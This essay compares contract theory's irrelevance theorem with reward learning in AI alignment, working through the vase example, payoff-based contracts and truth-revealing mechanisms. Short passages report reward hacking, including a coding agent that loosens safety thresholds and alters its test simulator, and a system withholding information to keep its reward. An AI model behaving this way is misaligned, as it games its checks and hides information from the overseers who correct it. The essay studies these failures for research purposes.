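# Whether Learning from Judgments of Outcomes Lets AI Designers Specify Payoffs Without Describing States

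## Why contracts and reward functions leave situations out

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies agreements about an uncertain future, and AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In both, people must write instructions now for circumstances that will arise later, and they tend to leave some circumstances out. In 1999 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that some of these omissions need not do any harm. Under certain conditions, parties who can foresee the probabilities of their possible payoffs are no worse off for being unable to describe future states of the world. Economists sometimes call this the irrelevance theorem. Reward learning, a common way of training AI systems, seems similar. People judge results, a program infers from their judgments what counts as good, and nobody lists the situations the system may meet.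 Whether the similarity holds depends on what people can say about the value of results, including results unlike any they have seen.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its way. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who foresees this can penalize breaking the vase. But the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every such disruption.

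In the version of the vase example in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), a robot is rewarded for each box it moves and learns its route in a room without obstacles. The vase appears only after deployment. The paper compares the robot with a human mover whose contract pays per box and doesn't mention vases. She walks around the vase because she reads unwritten terms into the agreement, but the robot has no such terms to read. Could its designer have avoided listing breakable things by having people rate finished jobs?

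### States, outcomes and payoffs

A state of the world, or state, is a full description of how things turn out, including which actions are possible and what each is worth to each party. The robot's path might be clear in one state and have a vase on it in another, where the robot can go around the vase but then moves nine boxes in the hour instead of ten. An outcome is the result that someone experiences or judges, such as ten boxes on the far side and a wet floor. A payoff is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a party. Suppose the owner gains 1 from each box and loses 50 if the vase breaks. Her payoff is then 9 for nine boxes and an intact vase, and −40 for ten boxes and a broken vase.

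A contract is an enforceable agreement about what each party does and receives. A complete contingent contract, in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's definition, fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state. Real contracts fall short of this even when they look complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties do not mean to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the agreement has no clause for either case. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, deliberately uses a loose definition, calling a contract incomplete if it depends less fully on the state than the parties might like.

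A reward function is the rule that gives an AI system a score, which training pushes the system to raise. Researchers define the rule's input differently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define it over all combinations of state and action. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, define it on outcomes alone, so how an outcome came about doesn't affect its score. A policy is what the trained system does in each situation, for instance "when the camera shows an obstacle, keep straight on". If the robot earns a reward of 1 per box, keeping straight on scores 10 and going around scores 9, so its highest-scoring policy is the one that leaves the owner 49 worse off.

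### Three reasons for incomplete contracts

Maskin finds three main explanations in the economic literature for why contracts leave situations out. Some facts are unverifiable, meaning that a court or other enforcer cannot establish them even though the parties may know them. The parties cannot foresee or describe some aspects of the state in advance, perhaps because there are too many possibilities to think about. Even the aspects they can foresee may cost too much to write down.

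He grants that the cost of writing a contract matters, but sets it aside because economists have no widely accepted principle for measuring it. He does accept that unverifiable facts limit what a contract can do. In his example, a seller spends money on research that makes a good more valuable, and a buyer spends money on an input that makes the good cheaper to produce. Each knows what the other has spent, but a court does not. If the results of that spending also depend on luck, the parties will ordinarily fall short of the best arrangement, however well they can describe the future.

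The irrelevance theorem concerns only the parties' inability to foresee or describe states. Maskin claims that this inability does not by itself leave them worse off than they would be if they could describe states fully.

The vase is a mild case of that inability, because everyone has the word and a designer who had thought of vases could have written the penalty in one line. A harder case would be a kind of damage that no one has a concept for yet. Contracts can also omit situations that the parties could have described. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, a 2026 study of AI agents that negotiate contracts in ordinary language, the agents left out contingencies that the language allowed them to express, and got less value from their contracts than a simple rule-based negotiator did.

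### The parallel with reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions go wrong for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps, and that both failings are routine and largely unavoidable. They set the reasons side by side:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: nobody can think of all contingencies | Bounded rationality: negative side effects |
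| Costly thinking and drafting | Costly engineering and design |
| Non-contractibility: variables that nobody can describe, or verify to an enforcer | Non-implementability: unsolved learning problems |
| Planned renegotiation | Planned iteration on rewards |
| Planned completion by a third party in a dispute | Planned completion by a third party |
| Strategic behavior | Adversarial blinding, reward preservation |

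In the last row, adversarial blinding means deliberately hiding some information from a learning system because this helps it cope better with new settings. Reward preservation is the worry that a system that expects people to rewrite its reward will withhold information to keep the old one.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Maskin and Tirole (1999) on non-contractibility, for contingencies that contracts omit because nobody can observe them, prove them to an enforcer or describe them unambiguously. The condensed conference version, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), cites it more narrowly, for what enforcers cannot verify at reasonable cost. Maskin and Tirole's paper is an odd one to cite here, because its best-known result is that failures of description need not matter. The 2018 version discusses several results from contract economics,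 but not that one.

The same passage of the 2018 version already presents reward learning as a response to limits on the rewards that engineers can specify. These techniques infer a reward function from people's behavior, or predict it from human feedback on a subset of actions. The paper does not address how far this response succeeds, or whether it works for the same reason as the irrelevance theorem.

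Two differences between contracts and rewards complicate the parallel. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise one of them, which is that a human agent has her own interests, whereas an AI system in principle has only the goal its designer sets. They reply that in practice the stated reward diverges from the intended goal, so the designer and the system pursue different objectives.

Contracts and reward functions also differ in what happens when they leave a situation out. If a contract has no term for a hurricane, the parties can notice the gap and bargain or go to court. A reward function, however, returns a number for every input it accepts. The per-box reward gives the job with the broken vase a 10, the same score as an ordinary good hour's work. Amodei and colleagues point out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no value to all the others. The robot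 therefore gets no signal that anything is missing, and neither does a designer who watches only the score.

### Recent uses of the parallel

Since 2025 several groups have developed the parallel between contracts and reward functions, and some of their results suggest that learned rewards also leave situations out. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) describe the training of a language model as a contract that consists of an action and a reward function. They argue that a reward function learned from human preferences reflects human values only within the scenarios that designers or annotators supplied. On this account, learning from judgments moves the gap from the rules to the examples. They also warn against taking the metaphor too literally, because talk of completing a contract suggests a deal between two well-defined parties and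 hides disputes over whose norms should count.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, extend the argument to AI systems that shop on people's behalf. They say that specifying a person's preferred choice from every possible set of products is generally as infeasible as writing a complete contract. They accept that some gap between what people want and what their agents choose is inevitable, and ask when an agent should fill in a missing preference and when it should defer to a human.

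*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) formalizes this problem. It builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that paying workers for a measurable task draws effort away from their other tasks, as when teachers paid by test scores teach to the test. Wang and Huang describe the quality of an AI system's work by N dimensions, of which the evaluators cover K, and define the incompleteness of the contract as κ = (N − K)/N. For the robot, if the two dimensions are the boxes and the vase and only the boxes are scored, κ is one half. They prove that a system with limited effort puts too little of it into the uncovered dimensions.

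Adding tools makes the problem worse in their model, because each interacting pair adds a new way for the work to go well or badly. If every pair interacts and evaluators manage one check per tool, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions but allow only 10 checks, so κ is about 0.82. A hundred tools create at least 5,050 dimensions and allow 100 checks, which raises κ to 0.98.

Wang and Huang state their axiom for any evaluation with fewer dimensions than the work it measures, but their proof assumes that evaluators score some dimensions and ignore the rest. An overall verdict on a finished job has only one dimension, yet if it weighted the boxes and the vase exactly as the owner does, a system that maximized it would do what she wants, and κ would not matter. Judging results is appealing because people may be able to take in more at a glance than they could ever list.

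Marklund and colleagues are doubtful for a different reason. They agree that rewarding outcomes is attractive because a designer can ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But they prove that, under their conditions, a reward function on outcomes is safe for a highly capable system to maximize only if it carries a prohibitive amount of information about what the designer wants. This applies equally to rewards written in code and rewards learned from data. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software of an energy grid and scores well when outages are few and simulated tests pass. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator. Designers can usually patch such a failure once they have identified it, but, as with the vase, there are too many possible failures to list in advance. However, the theorem assumes that the objective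 stays fixed and that, given the designer's true preferences, the reward function carries no further information about the environment. These assumptions fit a reward settled before deployment better than one that people keep correcting as they see what the system does.

Even an accurate verdict may be the wrong thing to train on. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of reward as the first move in a game, to which the language model responds. Standard training methods keep a model close to its original behavior. Suppose a model gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the two at 1 and 2. Training on those values raises the neutral answer to only about 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to about 69%, and the user's average payoff rises from 1.23 to 1.69. Like a payment in a contract,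 a reward is meant to bring about behavior, so the best reward need not equal the value of that behavior to the user.

### The proposal and its three tests

The idea that people might only have to judge results is older than these papers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended earlier work on training systems from human ratings to much more complex behavior. They wanted to handle tasks where people can recognize what they want but can't demonstrate it. With about an hour of human feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they saw no clear way to write a reward function by hand.

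The ambitious form of the proposal extends this from backflips to everything an AI system might do, so that people only have to judge results and nobody has to list situations. None of these works compares that proposal with the irrelevance theorem, so the comparison here is an inference from two literatures. In the theorem's terms, the proposal needs people's valuations to replace descriptions of states, and they can fail to do so in three ways.

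The payoffs may not be foreseeable. The parties to Maskin's contract have to know in advance what payoffs could arise and how probable each is, even if they cannot say what will produce them. Maskin concedes that this may be too much to expect of real people. The robot's owner would need some idea, before any vase appears, of how large her losses from accidents she has not described might be and how often to expect them.

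The owner's judgments may not be stable. If she rates the broken vase at −50 today and −5 next week, or if her answer changes with the wording of the question, the reward function has no single payoff to match.

A person's judgments of outcomes may also be impossible to elicit in usable form. She may have a settled view of how bad water damage is and still give a misleading rating, because she saw only a short clip of the job or because the water ran under the floor, where she could not see it.

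## How the irrelevance theorem replaces states with payoffs

In the simplest case, a buyer can reveal what a good is worth by saying yes or no. Maskin and Tirole (1999) describe this case in a footnote to *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. A seller will supply one unit of a good to a buyer. One good, the relevant one, will be worth v to the buyer, and every other good will be worth nothing. When the parties sign, they don't know which good will be relevant, and perhaps they can't describe the candidates, so their contract doesn't specify the good. Once the uncertainty is resolved, the seller describes a good, and the buyer either accepts it and pays v or rejects it and pays nothing.

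Suppose that v is 10 and the relevant good costs 3 to make. The buyer would refuse to pay 10 for a worthless good, so the seller offers the relevant one. She gains nothing by accepting at a price of 10, but a price of 9.99 would give her a reason to accept. The seller then collects almost the whole gain of 7, but the parties can share it however they like through a payment at signing. They never have to name the good, but they do have to know that v is 10.

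*Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) applies the same idea to research. A research unit tries to produce an innovation worth V to a client. The harder it works, the more likely it is to succeed, but the client cannot observe its effort. If the parties could describe the innovation beforehand, they would agree on a reward for delivering it. They can't, because the purpose of the research is to find out what the innovation is. Under Tirole's contract, the unit describes a technique afterwards, and the client either takes it and pays a fraction λ of V or turns it down and pays nothing. If V is 10 and λ is 0.6, the unit earns 6 for a useful technique and nothing for a useless one. A contract that described the innovation and promised 6 for it would give the unit the same reason to work hard.

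In Tirole's account, the parties cannot describe any technique when they sign, but they expect some number of techniques to be available and label them 1 to n. They also know that if the research succeeds, one technique will be worth V and the rest nothing. He concludes that for rational parties, contingencies are never unforeseen, only "at worst" indescribable.

Tirole has an imaginary critic object that a price agreed in advance can block a worthwhile trade. If the innovation turns out to be worth 5 and the agreed reward is 6, the client refuses it, and both sides lose a trade that could have benefited them. The general theorem has to cover parties who know only the probabilities of various payoffs and must later show which payoffs have come about.

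### Numbers in place of actions

Maskin and Tirole's general model has three dates. At date 0 the parties sign a contract. At date 1 each makes an investment that no court can verify, such as effort or spending on research. At date 2 both learn the state and carry out an action that a court can verify. The action has a physical part, such as which good to produce, and a money part, which the parties can describe at any time.

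Maskin and Tirole compare two cases. In the first, the parties can describe every state at date 0, and a complete contract assigns each state an action feasible in that state. Maskin and Tirole let the court verify the whole state, including what each action is worth to each party, to make this benchmark harder to match for parties who cannot describe states. In the second case, the parties cannot describe the physical actions or the circumstances at date 0. They can still do dynamic programming, which means choosing today's step by working back from the payoffs it will lead to. For that, they need at least a probability distribution over their possible payoffs.

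An example from Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his Nobel lecture, makes a good illustration. A power plant buys coal from the mine next door under a contract that runs for many years. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many potential impurities, and the parties find it hard to specify in advance what purity means. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. Suppose that at date 0 the two companies expect to have two options, and that they expect the payoffs to follow one of two patterns:

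| Pattern | Probability | Option 1: value to plant, cost to mine | Option 2: value to plant, cost to mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 6, 2 | 10, 3 |
| B | 0.3 | 6, 2 | 7, 5 |

Maskin and Tirole call each pattern a number-based payoff function. It gives each party i's payoff, πᵢ(j, yᵢ), from every numbered option j and payment yᵢ. An ordinary payoff function would have a physical action in place of j.

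The parties need not know which states make up the probability of 0.7. There may be a 0.4 chance that ash will cause the trouble and a 0.3 chance that sulfur will, with the same payoffs either way. The model requires only that the probability they assign to each pattern equal the total probability of the states that would produce it. The probabilities may also depend on the investments at date 1. For example, pattern A may become more likely if the mine buys better washing equipment.

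A number-based contract, written φ(π) = (j, y), fixes an option number j and a payment y for each pattern π of the two parties' payoff functions. The plant and the mine might agree on option 2 at a price of 7 under pattern A, and option 1 at a price of 4 under pattern B. The plant then gains 3 and the mine 4 under A, and each gains 2 under B. In both cases they have picked the option with the larger total gain without knowing what either option is.

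The parties still have to connect the numbers with real coal. The deciphering key, which Maskin and Tirole write as σ, assigns a physical action to each number, and they learn it only when the state arrives. If ash is the problem, σ(1) is high-ash coal and σ(2) is low-ash coal. If sulfur is the problem, σ(2) is low-sulfur coal. A state therefore has three components: the set of feasible actions, the payoffs by number, and the key. The contract at date 0 uses only the payoffs.

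A court cannot enforce φ directly, because it can verify neither the payoffs nor the key. The mine could falsely claim that pattern B had occurred or that high-ash coal was option 2. So the parties write a mechanism into the contract. At date 2, they propose actions and make claims about payoffs, and fixed rules use these moves to determine an action and a payment.

The rules may not depend on any physical property of an action, because the parties write them at date 0, when they cannot yet describe the actions. They can include a rule to carry out whatever party 1 proposes, but not a rule to produce the higher-quality good. In the coal example, the parties could not write a clause about low-ash coal unless somebody had already thought of ash. The rules can refer to who proposed an action, what payoffs someone claimed for it and what the other party chose when given an offer. Maskin and Tirole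 make one exception, for a fallback such as "no trade" that the parties can describe in any state. These rules cannot treat the ash state and the sulfur state differently, but a condition called welfare neutrality, which the next section covers, ensures that the parties lose nothing as a result.

### Testing a claim with an offer

Rules that never mention the coal can make the parties honest about its value. Maskin gives a procedure for the simpler case in which the parties will trade one unit of a single good. By date 2, both parties know the good's value v and its production cost c, but the court knows neither, as in his example of the seller who spends money on research and the buyer who invests in an input.

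Suppose the seller has spent 2 on research and the buyer has spent 1 on the input. The good is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 3 to make. At date 2 the seller announces a cost and the buyer announces a value. If neither objects, they trade at a price equal to the announced value plus the announced cost plus a constant k, which they agreed on at signing. Let k be −6. Honest announcements then give a price of 10 + 3 − 6 = 7. The buyer would prefer to announce a value of 6, which would lower the price to 3.

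The seller can challenge her announcement. She then pays him a fine f, and he offers her a choice between two deals. He picks them so that a buyer with the announced value would prefer one and a buyer with the true value would prefer the other. Here the deals can be no trade at a price of 0 and one unit at a price of 8. A buyer who valued the good at 6 would refuse the unit because she would lose 2 on it. This buyer gains 2 from the unit, so she takes it, which shows that she lied. The parties carry out the deal she chose, and the procedure ends.

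In general, the seller offers quantity q₁ at price p₁ or quantity q₂ at price p₂, where each quantity is 0 or 1. If v̂ is the announced value, the rules require that

q₁v̂ − p₁ > q₂v̂ − p₂,

so a truthful buyer will choose the first deal. The challenge succeeds if the buyer's real value reverses the ranking:

q₁v − p₁ < q₂v − p₂.

With the numbers above, the conditions are 0 > 6 − 8 and 0 < 10 − 8. Whenever v̂ differs from v, the seller can use any price between them to construct a pair of deals that satisfies both conditions. If the buyer had instead overstated her value as 12, the seller could offer her a choice between one unit at 11 and no trade, and she would turn down the unit that her announcement implied she wanted. If v̂ equals v, no pair of deals can satisfy both conditions because they contradict each other, so the seller cannot make an honest buyer appear to have lied.

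The buyer's choice is good evidence because she bears its consequences. She already owes the fine when she chooses, so her choice depends only on whether she would rather buy the unit for 8 or get nothing.

The fines give the buyer a reason to tell the truth and the seller a reason to challenge lies but not honest reports. Let f be 20. If the buyer lies and the seller challenges her, she pays 20 and then gains 2 on the trade, which leaves her 18 down. She would have gained 3 by telling the truth. The seller earns 5 on the unit and collects 20, whereas he would have earned nothing by letting the lie pass. If he challenges an honest buyer, he also collects 20, but the challenge fails and he must pay 2f, or 40, which leaves him 20 worse off.

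The payment of 40 has to go to a third party. If it went to the buyer, she could announce 6, wait for the challenge and then turn down the unit at 8, giving up a gain of 2 to receive 40. Paying an outsider removes this temptation, but it gives the two parties a reason to renegotiate and keep the money between them.

The buyer can test the seller's announcement in the same way. Suppose he announces a cost of 5 instead of 3, which would raise the price from 7 to 9. She can let him choose between selling at 4 and not trading. A seller with a cost of 5 would refuse to sell, but this one accepts because his cost is 3. Hart describes this half of the procedure for the coal mine, where the manager announces a cost, the power plant claims that the true cost is lower, and the test price is halfway between the two figures.

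Nobody has to describe the good at date 0, but Maskin assumes that the court can check at date 2 whether the delivered good has the features that suit the state. He adds that if the court cannot check this, the parties could settle those features with a similar round of announcements and challenges.

### Why the price rule leads to efficient investment

Truthful announcements make it possible to base the price on v and c, although no court can observe either. With a price of v + c + k, the seller's payoff after subtracting his production cost and his research spending e₁ is

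(v + c + k) − c − e₁ = v + k − e₁.

The production cost cancels out because the price reimburses it. His payoff is then the full value of the good minus his research spending, plus a constant. He therefore keeps spending on research as long as each extra unit adds more than one unit of value, which is also what the two parties would want if they pooled their gains.

The table compares this rule with a fixed price of 7, for three illustrative levels of research. The production cost is 3 throughout.

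| Research spending | Value to buyer | Seller's payoff at a fixed price of 7 | Price under the rule | Seller's payoff under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Value minus research spending is highest, at 8, when the seller spends 2. Under a fixed price he does best by spending 1, because the buyer gets all the benefit of better research. Under Maskin's rule he does best by spending 2.

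The buyer's payoff, with e₂ for her spending on the input, is

v − (v + c + k) − e₂ = −c − k − e₂.

Here the value cancels out. She bears the whole production cost through the price, so she keeps the full saving when her input lowers that cost, and she chooses the spending that minimizes c + e₂. The constant k affects neither decision and only divides the gains. In this example both parties gain if k is between −8 and −4, and at −6 each ends up with 2.

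### The theorem

With more than one possible good, the parties also have to reveal which actions are feasible and which number belongs to which action. Maskin and Tirole first show how they could do this when fines can be as large as necessary and each party's payoff is the value of the action plus money. Party 1 announces the list of feasible actions, both parties' payoffs for each number, and the deciphering key. Party 2 can accept the announcement, in which case the parties carry out what the number-based contract prescribes for those payoffs, or challenge it. If party 2 challenges, party 1 pays a large penalty P. If party 2 challenges party 1's claims about its own payoffs and the challenge fails, party 2 pays a penalty of 2P.

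In the coal example, let the mine be party 1 and pattern A the truth. If the mine leaves low-ash coal off its list, the plant can name the missing option, because a court can verify whether an action is feasible. If the mine says that low-ash coal costs it 5 when the real cost is 3, the plant can make it choose between delivering that coal for nothing and paying 4 to be released. A mine with a cost of 5 would pay the 4, but this mine delivers, which reveals that its cost is below 4. If the mine misstates what the coal is worth to the plant, the plant can announce its own figures, which the mine can test in a similar way.

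Theorem 1 does without unlimited fines and without that simple form of payoff. It starts from a complete contract that the parties could have written if they had been able to describe states, and from the number-based contract φ that gives the same payoffs. It then makes four assumptions:

- The complete contract is welfare-neutral.
- It is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no feasible alternative would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
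- The parties can describe a fallback (x⁰, y⁰), such as no trade, which is feasible in every state and which both like less than what the contract gives them. In symbols, x⁰ ∈ X and πᵢ(φ(π)) > uᵢ(x⁰, yᵢ⁰) for i = 1, 2, where X is the set of feasible actions and uᵢ is party i's payoff from a physical action and money. The fallback payment yᵢ⁰ also lies strictly between the least and the most that party i can receive.
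- The payments under φ lie strictly between those limits too, so there is always room to reward or punish either party.

Under these assumptions, a mechanism g exists whose rules mention no physical property of any action except the fallback, and which satisfies

uᵢ(g(s)) = πᵢ(φ(π)) for i = 1, 2

in every state and every subgame-perfect equilibrium s. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each party's plan is its best response at every point in the procedure, including points that honest play never reaches. The buyer's choice between no trade and a unit at 8 is such a point. She never faces it if she is honest, but she is honest because she can predict how she would choose.

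The equation requires payoffs to be equal but does not require actions to match. Earlier work on such mechanisms usually aimed to produce a particular physical result. Maskin and Tirole note that when nobody can describe the results in advance, the most one can ask is that the parties' payoffs match those in the contract.

In their proof, party 1 proposes a list of feasible actions and a smaller mechanism for choosing among them. Party 2 may challenge the proposal by producing a feasible action missing from the list, pointing to an infeasible one on it, or showing that the smaller mechanism could yield the wrong payoffs. If the challenge succeeds, party 2 may name any feasible action and payment. It can then do better than under φ, and because φ is Pareto-optimal, party 1 must do worse. So party 1 makes a correct proposal. If the challenge fails, both parties end up with something even worse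 than the fallback, so party 2 doesn't challenge a correct proposal. The smaller mechanism comes from a 1988 result by the economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo, which covers cases where the parties know the possible actions but a court cannot verify their payoffs.

Maskin and Tirole consider the conditions on the fallback and the payments to be mild. If these conditions hold only as weak inequalities, the parties can still come as close as they like to the payoffs under φ.

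They compare their result with an older one about financial markets, which they call a rough analogy. Arrow (1964), in *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, first published in French in 1953, asked how people could insure themselves against every possible state. People could trade claims on each good in each state, such as wheat to be delivered if there is a drought, but with 100 states and 50 goods this takes 5,000 markets. Arrow showed that 150 are enough, one for each state and one for each good. People first buy securities that each pay one unit of money if a particular state occurs. Once the state is known, they spend the money in ordinary markets for goods. Someone who will want 20 bushels of wheat in a drought, and expects each bushel to cost 3 then, buys 60 drought securities now.

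In the analogy, the securities correspond to the number-based contract, and the later purchases correspond to filling in the physical details. Arrow's traders also need foresight, since they can't decide how many securities to buy unless they know what goods will cost in each state. Unlike a number-based contract, however, the securities specify the states in which they pay. Arrow's traders also don't need to report their payoffs to anyone, so his result doesn't require anything like the challenges and fines.

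### Describing only one action

At date 2, the general mechanism requires party 1 to list every feasible action, which may be easier than listing every possible state at date 0 but could still be formidable. Maskin and Tirole show that the parties can nearly always avoid making this list by adding an opening round in which party 1 proposes one action and one payment. If party 2 accepts, the proposal is final. If party 2 refuses, it pays a small fee to an outsider and the full mechanism begins.

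In pattern A, the contract gives the plant 3 and the mine 4. If the mine proposes low-ash coal at a price of 8, the plant would gain only 2 by accepting. With a fee of 0.1, it can get 2.9 by refusing, which is the 3 from the full mechanism less the fee. The mine can therefore ask at most 7.1, which the plant accepts. As the fee shrinks, the price approaches the 7 in the contract. In equilibrium, the parties describe a single action and never play the full mechanism, but the option to play it keeps the opening proposal fair.

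That version still assumes that party 1 could list every action if it had to. Maskin and Tirole give another for cases where it can't. Party 1 announces the payoffs by number, but names only one action and gives its number. For a small fee, party 2 can ask which action belongs to some other number, or which number belongs to some other action, and can then challenge the answer. This version needs large penalties and a stronger form of welfare neutrality.

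Since the parties rarely get beyond the opening proposal, the outcome depends on what they believe would happen if they did. Maskin and Tirole do not expect anyone to use their general mechanisms, which they say are meant to show what rational parties could achieve by contract. Eighteen years after the theorem appeared, Hart knew of no case in which anyone had used one, and he concluded from this that contracting parties are not fully rational.

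Laboratory experiments give some support to his view. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2014), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, tested Moore and Repullo's mechanism, which inspired Maskin's. In a substantial number of cases it failed to produce truthful reports, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. Aghion and colleagues attribute this to participants' doubts about whether their trading partners were rational. The same doubts could arise in Maskin's version. If a seller foolishly challenges an honest buyer, he loses 20 overall, but she loses her 20 as well, because his 40 goes to an outsider. Honesty is therefore safe for her only if she trusts him to see that a false challenge would cost him money.

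A different design may avoid much of this trouble. In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) developed a two-stage mechanism that in theory still works when the parties are slightly uncertain about the state. In their experiments it produced more truthful reports than several earlier mechanisms, and it could also lead both sides of a trade to invest efficiently. Participants were willing to use it when they had the choice.

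## What the theorem requires of the parties

The procedures in the proof work only if the parties know a great deal. When they sign, they must share a probability distribution over their payoffs. Later, both must learn the state, and a court must be able to check which actions are feasible. The penalties must be large enough to deter lies. The contract must also be welfare-neutral, which rules out some ordinary incentive schemes.

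### A shared forecast of payoffs

The power plant and the mine began with a table of two payoff patterns and a probability for each. Suppose a third pattern occurs, in which every kind of coal costs more to supply than it is worth. The number-based contract has no entry for it. Maskin and Tirole's version with large fines requires party 1 (here the mine) to announce payoffs from the list the parties had in mind at signing, and fines it if it doesn't. An honest mine would have to either pay the fine or make a false report that the plant could challenge.

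A wrong probability does less damage than a missing pattern. The procedure at date 2 would still deliver what the contract prescribes, but the parties might have signed a poor contract or invested the wrong amount. Maskin and Tirole also assume that the parties agree on the probabilities. They call this a strong assumption and conjecture that the theorem would hold without it, although the best contract would change.

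*Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) points out that Maskin and Tirole's parties are aware of every payoff consequence and lack only the ability to describe what will cause it. An unaware party knows less than this and may miss some consequences altogether.

Pram and Schipper study what is still possible in that case in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025). A designer who is unaware of some possibilities may be unable to commit to a particular result for each case, but she can commit to a property of the result, such as efficiency given everything the participants know by the end. In their mechanism, people report what they want, then revise their reports as others raise new considerations. For example, a builder bidding for a project might learn from a rival that the ground could be contaminated, and change her bid. Pram and Schipper assume that each person's payoff depends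 only on her own information and that money adds to it one for one. The participants don't need to foresee their payoffs, but the guarantee is weaker than Maskin and Tirole's because it doesn't fix in advance what anyone will get.

Tirole has doubts about the shared forecast too. He suggests that people starting a difficult research program judge its likely return by analogy with earlier projects. Two parties will have different projects in mind, and may disagree about how far a comparison holds. He therefore expects asymmetric information, where one party knows something relevant that the other doesn't, to be the norm in such cases. He thinks bargaining and discussion are unlikely to remove it unless the parties' interests coincide.

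Whether the theorem holds can depend on when the parties acquire private information. If they have the same information at signing and acquire private information only by the time they trade, indescribability still does no harm, as Maskin and Tirole conjectured. But Kunimoto (2008), in *Indescribability and asymmetric information at the contracting stage*, showed that indescribability can matter if information is asymmetric at both stages. The theorem can therefore fail when the parties already have private information at signing, which is when Tirole expects them to have it.

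### Both parties must know what happened

Private information at the trading stage can still cause problems, even if describing states in advance would not solve them. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) show that even a little private information can undermine the kind of procedure Maskin and Tirole use.

In their example, a good is worth 14 to a buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low, and the buyer is supposed to pay the true value. She announces the quality and pays accordingly, unless she announces "low" and the seller challenges her. If he does, she pays a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 6. If she accepts, the seller receives both the fine and the 6. If she refuses, he also pays a fine of 9, and each of them gets the good with probability one half.

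This works when both the buyer and the seller know the quality. A buyer who has called a good "low" when it is worth 14 would gain 8 by accepting and 7 on average by refusing. She accepts and ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, whereas she would have ended up with 0 by telling the truth. If the good is worth 10, she would gain 4 by accepting and 5 on average by refusing, so she refuses, and the seller has no reason to challenge her.

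Now suppose the buyer and seller each see only a signal of the quality. The seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 times and the buyer's once in 10,000. Both qualities are initially equally likely. If the buyer always reported her signal honestly, a seller who saw "high" and heard "low" would be about 99% sure that his own signal was wrong, so he would not challenge her. But then a buyer who saw "high" could say "low" and pay 10 for a good worth about 14. Honest reporting therefore cannot be an equilibrium, and making both signals more accurate in the same way doesn't restore it.

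Aghion and colleagues prove that a wide class of step-by-step mechanisms has a similar weakness for any goal that isn't monotonic. A goal is monotonic if the right outcome stays right whenever a change of state doesn't lower it in anybody's ranking. Making the buyer pay the good's true value isn't monotonic. Trade at 10 is the right outcome when the good is worth 10. The buyer likes that trade even better when the good is worth 14, but the goal then requires her to pay 14. The goals that contract theorists usually study aren't monotonic either.

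### A court that can check and fines that hurt

If the plant complains that the mine has left low-ash coal off its list, the court must decide whether the mine could supply it. If the court can't tell, it might let the mine hide its most valuable option, or let the plant collect a fine over coal that nobody can produce.

Checking feasibility is easier than judging what coal is worth to each company, but somebody still has to do it. Tirole observes that judges, being human, may not put enough effort into a case, may lack the background to understand what the parties tell them, or may collude with one side.

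The fines must also be large enough to deter false challenges. In Maskin's procedure with a good worth 10 that costs 3 to make, the honest price was 7 and the seller gained 4. Suppose the fine f is only 1. The seller could challenge an honest buyer and offer her a choice between no trade and one unit at 9.90. She would take the unit, so the challenge would fail. He would collect 1, pay 2 and make 6.90 on the sale, for a total of 5.90, which is more than the 4 he gains without a challenge. With a fine of 20 he would lose 13.10, but this deters him only if he has the 40 that he would owe for a failed challenge. Theorem 1 replaces unlimited fines with milder conditions, but it still requires each party to have something to lose. Tirole lists a lack of wealth among the reasons why real contracts achieve less than the theory allows.

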